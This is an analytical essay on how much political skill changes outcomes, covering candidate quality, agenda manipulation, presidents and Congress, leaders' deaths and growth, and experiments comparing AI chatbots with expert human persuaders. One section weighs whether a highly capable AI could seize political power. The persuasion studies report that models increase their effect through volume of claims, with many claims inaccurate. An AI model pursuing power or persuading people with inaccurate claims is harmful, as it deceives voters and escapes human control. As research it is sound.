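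Good candidates tend to run in elections they are more likely to win. Someone with a promising career will often wait for an open seat in a favourable year, while a hopeless district gets whoever is willing to run. Suppose an ordinary nominee would get 53% of the vote where strong candidates run and 45% where weak ones run, and a strong candidate gets 2 points more than a weak one would in the same race. Strong candidates will then average 10 points more than weak ones, and a comparison that ignores where they ran will overstate the value of quality fivefold.

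WAR scores remove much of this bias by comparing each candidate with the presidential result in the same district, but they still depend on the opponent. If an incumbent is so formidable that no serious challenger runs, her score also includes the challenger's weakness. If two excellent candidates meet in a swing district, their advantages cancel out and both score close to zero. Split Ticket (2022) found that the Republicans had weak nominees in swing districts that year, yet the Democrats won only one more seat than they would have with generic candidates on both sides.

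The adjustments can remove some skill along with the bias. Incumbents have already won an election, so part of the incumbency advantage may be the ability that won it. Split Ticket also makes a small adjustment for money, though it acknowledges that raising money is part of being a strong candidate.

Scores for individuals are less reliable still, because two serious methods can differ on whether the same politician helped or hurt their party. Morris and Rieke (2025), in *The U.S. House candidates who moved the needle in 2024*, introduced a rival measure that compares candidates with a forecast that doesn't use the presidential result. Split Ticket complains that such a method can rate Mariannette Miller-Meeks as an overperformer, although she won by 0.2 points in an Iowa district that Trump carried by 8.

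### A flat curve or a narrow range

Differences in political skill among humans have some effect. A good advertisement is often 50% more persuasive than an average one, and groups of candidates differ by a few points of vote share after analysts adjust for their districts. Differences in skill may matter more among the weakest candidates, since a disastrous candidate can lose far more votes than most good ones seem to gain.

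The effect of extra skill is harder to judge among people who are already highly skilled. Professionals made the advertisements, and nearly all the House candidates had won a party's nomination. As with presidential campaigns, their results could be similar because they differ little in ability or because extra ability adds little at their level.

Choosing advertisements is an exception because experiments show how far human judgement falls short of the best possible choice. Practitioners choose little better than chance, and perfect foresight would make the advertisement chosen from a set of ten 79% more effective. Human campaigners are therefore clustered near the bottom of the possible range for this task, but better choices would win few extra votes because the average advertisement wins so few. The same calculation can't be made for writing a new message or deciding what a candidate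 should stand for, because a more able campaigner would not be limited to options that other people had produced. The 2026 contest between human persuaders and AI systems is more direct evidence about performance above the human range.

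## Political skill beyond persuading voters

Most of the evidence on persuasion and forecasting comes from American general elections, where it is unusually hard for a skilled politician to stand out. Both sides have money and experienced staff, everyone knows the rules and the date in advance, and most voters will follow their party whatever the campaigns do. But much of politics happens outside general elections, as when parties choose leaders, coalition partners divide up ministries, and committees decide which bills reach a vote. A few dozen people may make such a decision, and one of them usually has some control over the options.

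### Changing the choice and leaving the chooser alone

The political scientist William Riker invented the word *heresthetics*, from a Greek word for choosing, for the art of winning by arranging the choice other people face. Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to mergers of local governments, describe it as exploiting attitudes an audience already has to turn likely losers into winners. They contrast it with rhetoric, which tries to persuade. A politician can win without changing anyone's preferences by changing which alternatives are available, the order in which people vote on them, or the issue that seems to be at stake.

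Suppose a council of three has one plot of land and three ideas for using it.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | park | library | car park |
| Brown | library | car park | park |
| Costa | car park | park | library |

Ahmed and Costa prefer the park to the library, Ahmed and Brown prefer the library to the car park, and Brown and Costa prefer the car park to the park. Every option therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one. If the chair puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner up against the third, the option kept until last always wins. The park beats the library but then loses to the car park, the library beats the car park but then loses to the park, and the car park beats the park but then loses to the library.

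The members might anticipate this. When the car park is due to come last, Ahmed can work out that if the park wins the first round, the car park will win the second, and he likes the car park least. He votes for the library instead, and it wins both rounds. If all the members think ahead like this, a chair who wants the car park has to match it against the library first and leave the park until last, whereas leaving the car park until last worked when they didn't think ahead. Thinking one step further than the others determines the outcome here, so the returns to skill are as steep as they can be.

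The trick depends on majority preferences that run in a circle, and such circles may be rare. If three members rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a circle, or one in 18. In the rest, one option beats both others and wins whatever the order of the votes. The chair can then change the result only by keeping that option off the agenda or by raising a new issue that changes how members see the choice.

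Riker's *The art of political manipulation* (1986) tells twelve stories of real manoeuvres, including the parliamentary trick that defeated the Equal Rights Amendment in the Virginia Senate in 1980. Another is about Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas, who competed for a Senate seat from Illinois in 1858. Douglas, a Democrat, believed that the settlers of each western territory should decide whether to allow slavery, and the Supreme Court had ruled a year earlier that Congress could not ban it there. At a debate in Freeport, Lincoln asked whether the settlers could still lawfully keep slavery out. Saying no would offend many voters in Illinois, while saying yes would offend the Southern Democrats whose support Douglas needed to become president. Douglas said yes and kept his seat, but his party split in 1860 and Lincoln won the presidency. In Riker's reading, Lincoln won by raising an issue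 that divided his opponent's supporters, without changing anyone's mind about slavery.

Historians have good reasons to doubt that Lincoln's question had such a large effect. Douglas had already given much the same answer in public, and many Southern Democrats had turned against him months earlier, when he opposed a pro-slavery constitution for Kansas. Even if every vote against Lincoln in 1860 had gone to a single opponent, he would still have won the Electoral College, because he had outright majorities in enough Northern states. A united Democratic party might have won over some of his voters, but the question probably exposed a split that already existed. We also can't learn from a book of successful manoeuvres how many similar ones failed.

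### Can presidents persuade anyone?

The best-known case for individual skill in government comes from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House. In *Presidential Power* (1960), he argued that a president's power is the power to persuade. By this he mostly meant bargaining, in which a president has to convince other powerful people that what he wants is also in their interest. Neustadt thought they would give way more readily to a president they considered good at getting results. Cohen, Bond and Fleisher (2013), in *Placing Presidential-Congressional Relations in Context*, quote Neustadt's advice that a new president should start with "vivid demonstrations of his tenacity and skill."

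George Edwards, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, holds the opposite view. A review of his book *The Strategic President* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his reply to Neustadt: "Presidential power is not the power to persuade." Edwards (2020), in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership*, points out that Ronald Reagan and Bill Clinton had reputations as excellent communicators, yet more Americans opposed than supported most of their policy initiatives. After they campaigned for a policy, opinion usually moved away from them. Reagan repeatedly spoke on television in favour of aid to the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but complained in his memoirs that few people cared and that many didn't know where Nicaragua was. Barack Obama's health reform still lacked majority support six years after it passed. Donald Trump seemed a good test of the theory because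 he had promoted himself for decades. Edwards wrote a book about whether Trump was an exception and concluded that he wasn't, because he could not win the public over on health care, taxes, immigration or trade.

This is fairly strong evidence that presidents rarely produce large shifts in opinion. It is weaker evidence that their speeches have no effect, because nobody knows how opinion would have changed without them. Presidents have the most reason to campaign for policies that are in trouble, and their campaigns provoke expensive opposing campaigns. The two could partly cancel out.

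Edwards makes a similar argument about Congress, where most members have made up their minds before a president tries to influence them. When Franklin Roosevelt called Congress into special session in 1933, he planned to ask for little more than a banking law, legal beer and budget cuts. The House passed the banking bill after 38 minutes of debate, although members had only one copy of it. Roosevelt saw how willing Congress was and kept it in session, and it passed 15 major laws. Lyndon Johnson passed his major social programmes after the 1964 landslide had given liberals majorities in both houses. "We had the right majority," the House majority leader recalled. The Democrats lost 47 House seats in 1966, and Johnson then found it much harder to pass laws, although he had presumably not become less skilful.

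Johnson's changing fortunes show that conditions matter a great deal, but to show that skill doesn't matter, we would need to compare presidents of different ability in the same conditions. Edwards calls recognizing and exploiting opportunities the essential skill of a president, and he blames presidents for disasters they could have avoided, such as Roosevelt's plan to pack the Supreme Court and George W. Bush's attempt to change Social Security. Reagan's advisers knew in 1981 that their chance would not last, so they concentrated on the economy and defence, ignored divisive social issues and won large changes before a recession made Congress much less cooperative. If such chances are rare and short, an actor who is better at spotting them could achieve far more than a rival with the same office. However, it is easy to identify an opportunity after somebody has used it successfully, so we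 can't tell from Edwards's cases how much a better judge of opportunities would have gained.

### Skill and votes in Congress

Roll-call votes allow a more systematic test. In *The President in the Legislative Arena*, Bond and Fleisher (1990) studied votes from 1953 to 1984 and found that a president's success depended much more on the party and ideological makeup of Congress than on his bargaining ability or popularity.

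Cohen and colleagues later asked whether Obama had done better than his circumstances would predict. They measured the share of contested votes the president's side won each year, and predicted it mainly from party control, presidential approval, how often the parties voted against each other and whether the president was in his first year. The table compares Obama's first two years with predictions based only on votes up to 2008.

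| Chamber and year | Predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| House, 2009 | 88.5 | 93.2 |
| House, 2010 | 92.0 | 85.7 |
| Senate, 2009 | 71.4 | 97.6 |
| Senate, 2010 | 63.3 | 75.0 |

The House figures leave little for skill to explain, but party control has a very large effect. Bush won 78% of contested House votes in his first six years and 22.5% after the Democrats took the chamber. The model implied that Obama's success rate would fall from 86% to 17% when the Republicans took it in 2011. No plausible difference in political skill between two presidents would have an effect that large.

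The Senate results are harder to dismiss. When Cohen and colleagues included 2009 and 2010 in the data, Obama's success in 2009 was still 20.6 points above the prediction, just short of their threshold for an unusual result. This test would therefore probably miss the effect if a president's skill won an extra tenth of all contested Senate votes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that skill explains Obama's result because they know of no theory on which it would work better in one chamber. One possible reason is that the Senate has fewer than a quarter as many members as the House and its rules let individual senators obstruct business, so a few good bargains could matter more. But the simpler explanation is probably the size of the Democratic majority, which the model ignores and which was close to the 60 votes needed to overcome obstruction.

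A larger weakness is that nobody in this research measured skill directly. The usual method is to predict each president's success from his circumstances and see whether presidents with a reputation for skill beat the prediction. Lockerbie and Borrelli's *Getting Inside the Beltway* (1989) reports that historians tend to find that skill matters, while quantitative researchers find little or no relationship between skill and success. Teodoro and Bond's *What Can Sabermetrics Tell Us about Presidential Success?* (2017) used two methods that each predicted presidents' yearly success with about 90% accuracy. But the methods' estimates of who had beaten expectations were uncorrelated, so a president's score depended on the choice of method. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that political skill should not be dismissed as irrelevant, but they think it is rarely enough to overcome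 the limits set by context.

Roll calls also come late in the process. A president who talks his party out of a hopeless bill, or rewrites it until it can pass, has changed the result before anyone votes. Bond and Fleisher acknowledge in their 1990 book that a president's greatest influence on policy comes from the agenda he pursues and how he packages it. This kind of influence is close to heresthetics, and a count of votes won hardly measures it.

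Johnson's earlier career is the best single example of how effective bargaining can be in a small body. When he became the Democrats' leader in the Senate in 1953, the job carried almost no formal power, and both of his predecessors had lost their seats. His biographer Robert Caro describes how Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged exchanges of committee seats that left many of them better off and owing him favors. He did not need to be liked to do this, and many senators distrusted him. Comparing him with his predecessors is informative because they held the same office, but the comparison covers only three men in different years, and it comes from a biographer who chose Johnson because of what he achieved.

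### Leaders who died in office

If individual leaders matter, a change of leader should have measurable effects. But countries often replace leaders because of a crisis, so a recovery under a new leader may have nothing to do with that leader. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. They excluded assassinations because these may be a response to events in the country. This left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data on economic growth.

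For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth goes up and down anyway, so the size of the change in one country proves little. They asked instead whether the changes around deaths were more spread out than changes at other times. If good leaders tend to follow bad ones about as often as the reverse, the average change will be near zero even when leaders matter a lot. It was in fact −0.1 percentage points a year, but the variance of the changes was 31% higher than expected. They converted this into the effect of a leader with the formula

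θ² = (J − 1) × σ² ÷ T

Here J is the variance of the changes relative to what chance would produce (1.312), σ is the standard deviation of annual growth in these countries (6 percentage points) and T is the number of years on each side (5). This gives a θ of about 1.5. If the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next, a leader one standard deviation better than another therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. For comparison, Jones and Olken ran the same test on dates five and six years before the deaths and found nothing unusual.

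The result comes from autocrats, for whom J was 1.621, which gives an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was especially strong under autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it rose from −7.7% under Samora Machel to 2.4% under his successors. But Jones and Olken found no effect on average in the poorest countries, perhaps because leaders there can give any order but lack a state that can carry it out.

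The study measures how much difference leaders make to growth, but it doesn't isolate the effect of their intelligence or political skill. "Leader quality" here covers anything about a leader that affects growth, including his beliefs, his goals and his choice of advisers. Mao kept control of China for 27 years, which took great political skill, yet the economy did badly under him. Patel distinguishes intelligence from power, but we also need to distinguish being good at holding power from using it well. The study also can't identify which leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contribution of individual leaders and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Easterly and Pennings accept the evidence that leaders matter in general, but note that we can learn little from it about any particular leader.

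For the four-premise argument, the result mainly affects how much there is to gain from winning power, since an autocrat with few constraints can change the course of a whole economy. The result for democracies is somewhat reassuring, but growth is a demanding test because a democratic leader could change foreign policy or civil liberties a good deal without affecting growth at all.

### An efficient market for power

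Some people who argue about AI risk think that power is like the stock market, where easy gains rarely last. They argue that ambitious people have looked for shortcuts for thousands of years, and that when someone finds a new one, others notice and close it. People respond even to odd events they can't explain, whereas a software flaw stays until someone repairs it. On this view, a very clever AI would meet resistance long before it ruled anything.

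Their opponents point to Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler. Each rose from a modest position to control of a powerful state, so it can't be impossible, and something more capable than a human should find it easier. Sceptics reply that these men still depended on other people and were lucky to live in times of war or revolution, which no one can arrange at will. The opponents accept that circumstances mattered, but argue that an actor who can wait for a crisis doesn't need to cause one. They also deny that it was all luck. Lenin and Hitler both set out their aims in writing years before they took power. Open ambition on that scale is far more common among dictators than among ordinary people, which suggests that it helps.

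This argument suffers from survivorship bias, because history remembers the people who succeeded. Suppose that in some century 10,000 people have the ambition and the plans to become dictators, and 10 of them succeed. Suppose another 10 dictators come from a billion people without such plans. Half of all dictators would then have a very rare trait that made success 100,000 times more likely. Yet 999 in every 1,000 people with that trait would fail.

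It is easy to find leaders who failed to take power. General Georges Boulanger was so popular in Paris in January 1889 that many people expected him to seize power, but he fled the country within months. Lavr Kornilov, the commander of the Russian army, moved troops against Petrograd in 1917 and failed, about two months before Lenin succeeded in the same collapsing state. Hitler went to prison after his first attempt, in 1923. Lenin told an audience in January 1917 that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. He did not foresee his own chance a few weeks before the tsar fell, which makes it doubtful that he had a reliable method for taking power.

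These cases suggest only that the market for power is sometimes inefficient, and it seems to be least efficient when institutions are breaking down and rivals have little time to respond. They can't show how much of the success came from ability, because they don't compare able contenders with less able ones who were equally ambitious. They also can't show how a contender with abilities far outside the human range would fare, because every contender was a human competing with other humans. Share prices that leave no easy profit for ordinary investors may still leave one for a firm with much better information. It is also uncertain whether society would adapt to such a contender, since people have only ever had to adapt to one another.

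### Where returns may be steeper

Political skill is most likely to change outcomes in small bodies. In a committee that divides five to four, one member can change the result by switching sides, whereas even a very close statewide election is usually decided by thousands of votes. A negotiator can also learn what one committee member wants and offer it, which no campaign can do for every voter. The reasoning is sound and Johnson's years in the Senate fit it, but nobody has measured how much more a better negotiator gets. The other members are usually professionals too, and they will deal with the same negotiator again, so a trick that works once may lose the negotiator a good deal of trust.

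Unclear rules should help whoever understands them best, as in the council example, and weak rules leave whoever wins with more freedom to act. The first claim rests on logic and selected stories. The second has statistical support from Jones and Olken, but it concerns what leaders do with power, not how they get it. Crises probably make good judgement more valuable because they bring many decisions at once and leave rivals little time to copy a successful move. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from cases that historians chose because something remarkable happened. Primaries are the only one of these settings with experimental evidence. Contact seems to move more votes in primaries than in general elections, but the estimate is very imprecise.

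A lottery in Britain's House of Commons could provide better evidence on small bodies. Each session, the House draws lots to decide which backbenchers get priority for their own bills. Researchers could ask colleagues beforehand how skilled each member is, then compare how far bills get among members with a similar place in the draw. The lottery would keep the more skilled members from choosing the better opportunities, a problem that spoils most comparisons between politicians.

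## How persuasive AI is in a conversation

Premise 4 holds that voters themselves set the limit on persuasion. If so, a more skilled persuader should soon reach that limit. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this easier to test because researchers can compare them with human persuaders on similar audiences. Almost all of this research consists of survey experiments with paid participants.

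In the first few years, the models were about as persuasive as people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a study in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 personal data about each reader, but the tailored messages were not detectably more persuasive than generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear gain from tailoring, or from letting people talk with the model. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 24 models, each limited to a single message, and found that further increases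 in size added less and less persuasive power.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of models with people, from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so there was no detectable difference. But the results varied a lot between studies. The search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message. The average therefore fairly summarizes early models that mostly wrote short texts, but it is weak evidence about what a recent model can do in a conversation.

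### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

In December 2025 Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in Nature on conversations about real elections. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans how they felt about Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then had each person chat with a model that argued for one of the two. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the model had instructions to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and that it moved its candidate's opponents more than supporters.

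Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to The Doctor Will See You Now. The outlet puts the effect at roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Harris voters moved less in the other direction, by 1.51 points according to the same outlet and by more than two according to Brewminate. The average shift was about ten points in Canada, with 1,530 participants, and in Poland, with 2,118. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came in a 500-person test on a ballot measure.

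A shift of 3.9 points on such a scale could mean that every Trump supporter disliked Harris slightly less and none of them changed their vote, so the figure is not the percentage of voters who switched. The comparison with advertisements is indirect, because other researchers tested the advertisements on different people in different years. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made some of them wary and led others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

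### What made some models more persuasive

The largest set of experiments concerns policies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points, measured against people who had no persuasive conversation.

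The models were clearly more persuasive in conversation. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by about 7 points, and a conversation with it moved them by nearly 3 points more. For GPT-4.5, conversation added 3.6 points. The samples were large enough that this result outweighs earlier studies that found no benefit from interaction.

Larger models were also more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. This result is more encouraging for large models than the single-message study's, but each further point still takes about four times as much computing power as the one before. Among models that AI companies had finished and released themselves, size had no reliable link with persuasiveness. For example, GPT-4o as released in March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1),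 which were probably much larger.

*Post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a product, mattered more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of only 8.6 points, although it was thought to be the same size as the March 2025 version. In a head-to-head test, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

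The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They taught a second model to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at every turn, and sent the one predicted to change it most. This added 2.3 points for open models that had received only basic post-training. A small model that can run on a laptop rose from about 6 to 9 points, making it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. For the companies' finished models, the same method added only about 0.6 points. Using personal information about the participant, including their reasons for their view, added 0.4 points.

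Instructions made a larger difference. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could had an effect of 8.3 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence raised that to 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal stories, both did worse than the plain instruction. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined everything that worked, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed. Nearly 30% of that version's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

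### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Unlike these experiments, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models with real campaign material. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others had found chatbots no more persuasive than human campaign material.

In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people and had some of them chat with one of four newer models, while others watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video or something unrelated to politics. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so these effects are true percentage points. The chatbots moved opinion by 20.3 percentage points, and the video by 13.5, on letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

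The second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from the earlier study. That estimate was 9.7 percentage points, or 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. Their lead is nearly 8 points with the adjustment and about 4 without it, a large change given that the two groups looked much alike.

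The newer models are probably more persuasive than a standard advertisement in this setting. But the typical chatbot wrote 614 words to each participant, several times what a person can say in a minute. A campaign worker given as much time as the chatbot might have come closer to its effect than the advertisement did.

In November 2025 Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models, on 6,157 people. This time the models always argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of them, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. The order hardly changed between issues, so models seem to differ in persuasiveness, but general ability doesn't explain the order well. Grok 4 came last, even though xAI reported at its release that July that it scored about twice as high on a very hard expert-level exam as a leading model from three months earlier.

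### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for people who could persuade better than AI models. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after talking with a persuader, without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

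The human persuaders were 132 ordinary people, roughly the top tenth of a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers who had each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. Everyone except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

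After the debaters lost to the AI, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points, compared with control) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
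| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's figure is its average in the first two experiments, or about 12.9 with the third included. The AI led on all ten proposals and in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with a person.

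Few other data come as close to measuring the returns to skill directly. Persuasiveness rises with skill across the human range, but slowly, and a coached, world-class debater beats an ordinary person by 5 points. Individuals within the same group differed even less, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the best of 56 debaters would be expected to beat the average one by only about 1.6. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's, and the highest was 9.9.

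Talent probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the groups. If ordinary people also differ by about 0.7 points, a tournament that picked out the top tenth perfectly would raise the average by 1.2 points, but the winners did 2.5 points better. The winners had also practiced for three hours and stood to earn more. Coaching had no statistically clear effect when Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters' performance with their own earlier performance.

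The AI moved people by 14 points in a quarter of an hour, more than the limit of about 10 that a reader could reasonably have inferred from the human results alone. So for opinions on policy, some of that limit was due to the human persuaders rather than their listeners, and premise 4 is too strong.

### Better judgement or more words

Speed and message length help to explain the AI's lead over the coached debaters. In one condition (the row for the AI at human speed), Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about the length of a debater's message. Its estimated lead fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

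| Persuader | Words per message | Messages | Total words (approx.) | Factual claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 | 5 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 |
| AI | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 |

The unrestricted AI wrote nearly seven times as much as the debaters and had about 1.4 times their effect. Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains the difference in effect. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower, and how well they felt understood about 7 points lower.

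The table does not fit this explanation perfectly. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but persuaded no better. Per claim, the debaters seem to have been at least as persuasive, perhaps because they chose better claims or did something else well. Chen and colleagues found a bigger exception when they instructed GPT-5 to use facts, which reduced its effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They also found no relation between how much a model cited sources and numbers and how far people moved. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, was most strongly related to persuasion, although people who are already changing their minds may invite such suggestions. The AI's lead is well established to have depended on how much and how fast it could write, but it is less certain that the facts persuaded people.

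Volume also helps explain the results of older studies, which compared a single message from a model with one from a person. The messages were about equally long and the person had all the time they needed, so the AI's speed gave it no advantage. The two were about equally persuasive, as were the debaters and the slowed AI.

So the AI's lead doesn't seem to come from superhuman judgement about people. The 2025 experiments also suggest this, since information about the participant and careful choice between drafts each added less than a point to the best models' persuasive effect. No human can recall three dozen relevant claims about any of ten policies and set them out in seconds, but the rules may have exaggerated the value of this ability. People could not paste text, or type while they waited for an answer, so they could not use prepared paragraphs as a campaign volunteer could.

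Adding more claims brings diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If the logarithmic pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 115 claims in total, or nearly 6,000 words at the same density, which is more than most people would read in a chat. A future model could be more persuasive by choosing better claims, but none of these experiments measures that effect separately.

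Accuracy seems to matter little to listeners. In research from 2026, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people thought their conversation partner had made things up. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But nobody was there to point out errors in these conversations, as an opponent would try to do in an election.

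### How much is left months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, after a median of ten months. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero and left the AI 1.5 points ahead.

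In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the later study, 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months. Had that effect shrunk by 60% every month, it would have been far too small to measure by then. The models and issues were different, so the two figures don't make a proper curve, but they suggest that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. A campaign that held its conversations a month before election day could expect to lose more than half of their effect by the vote.

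The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants were just being polite, because someone who raised a rating to please the researchers has little reason to keep it raised ten months later. But this is evidence that only about 2 points of the effect were real, and we can't tell from it how much of the other 11 points was real change that faded.

### Signing petitions and giving money

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people to act, since changing an opinion takes no effort. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and voting reform. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. A conversation with a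 model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

How much a model or strategy changed opinions was a poor guide to how many signatures it produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

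With so few versions to compare, these correlations are very imprecise. By the usual approximation, the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second could be higher. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relation harder to detect. But opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had, which is another reason to think the two kinds of effect are distinct. Political scientists make the same distinction between persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters.

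This matters for elections because campaigns need both to change minds and to get supporters to vote. The AI's advantage in facts may help it win over opponents but do little to raise turnout among supporters. Experiments that measure only opinions will miss any effect AI has on turnout. Experiments that measure petition signing may also be a poor guide to turnout, because signing a petition at the end of a survey is much easier than going out to vote.

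In the fourth experiment of the 2026 contest, the AI competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. People who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The researchers had told the AI to explain what a single donation achieves, which they knew was an effective way to get people to act.

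The AI's threefold advantage over the canvassers is impressive, but the canvassers had to type, and their experience is in speaking to people. The money at stake was also small, and participants had only just received it. About four and a half months later, when Hackenburg and colleagues gave people another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they donated.

### Why policy opinions move more than votes

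The AI moved Britons by 14 points on policies and likely Trump voters by about 4 points on Harris. One reason is that candidates come with an obvious party label and most policies don't. Kalla and Broockman found the same divide in the field between ballot measures and partisan races. Another reason is that new information has less effect when people already know a candidate well, as in Kalla and Broockman's tests of messages about Biden and Trump. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

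A short text by GPT-4o moved opinions on policies by 7 points, whereas one presidential advertisement moves vote choice by less than 1 percentage point, even among people who have just watched it. Most of this gap arises because opinions on policies are easier to change than votes, so comparing a chatbot's effect on policy opinions with an advertisement's effect on votes exaggerates the chatbot's advantage.

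A voter's opinion on one policy is also only a small part of what decides her vote. Suppose half of her rating of a candidate depends on party loyalty and the other half on ten policies that count equally. If an AI moves her by 14 points on one policy, her rating of the candidate changes by 0.7 points. Real voters don't add things up so neatly, and some care about a single issue above all others, but for most of them the effect on the vote should be far smaller than the effect on the opinion. In 2026 the debaters also chose the test policies because they expected to argue them well. This was fair to both sides but may have made all the effects larger than usual.

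### What paid participants leave out

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In the 2026 contest they had to stay for at least two exchanges and typically stayed for 14 minutes. They heard only one side and answered the questions right after the conversation. People who sign up for such studies may also be more willing than others to discuss politics with a stranger. Each of these probably makes the effects larger than they would be in a campaign. A chatbot should lose less of its effect outside a survey than a television advertisement does, at least with people who reply to it, but these studies don't measure how much less.

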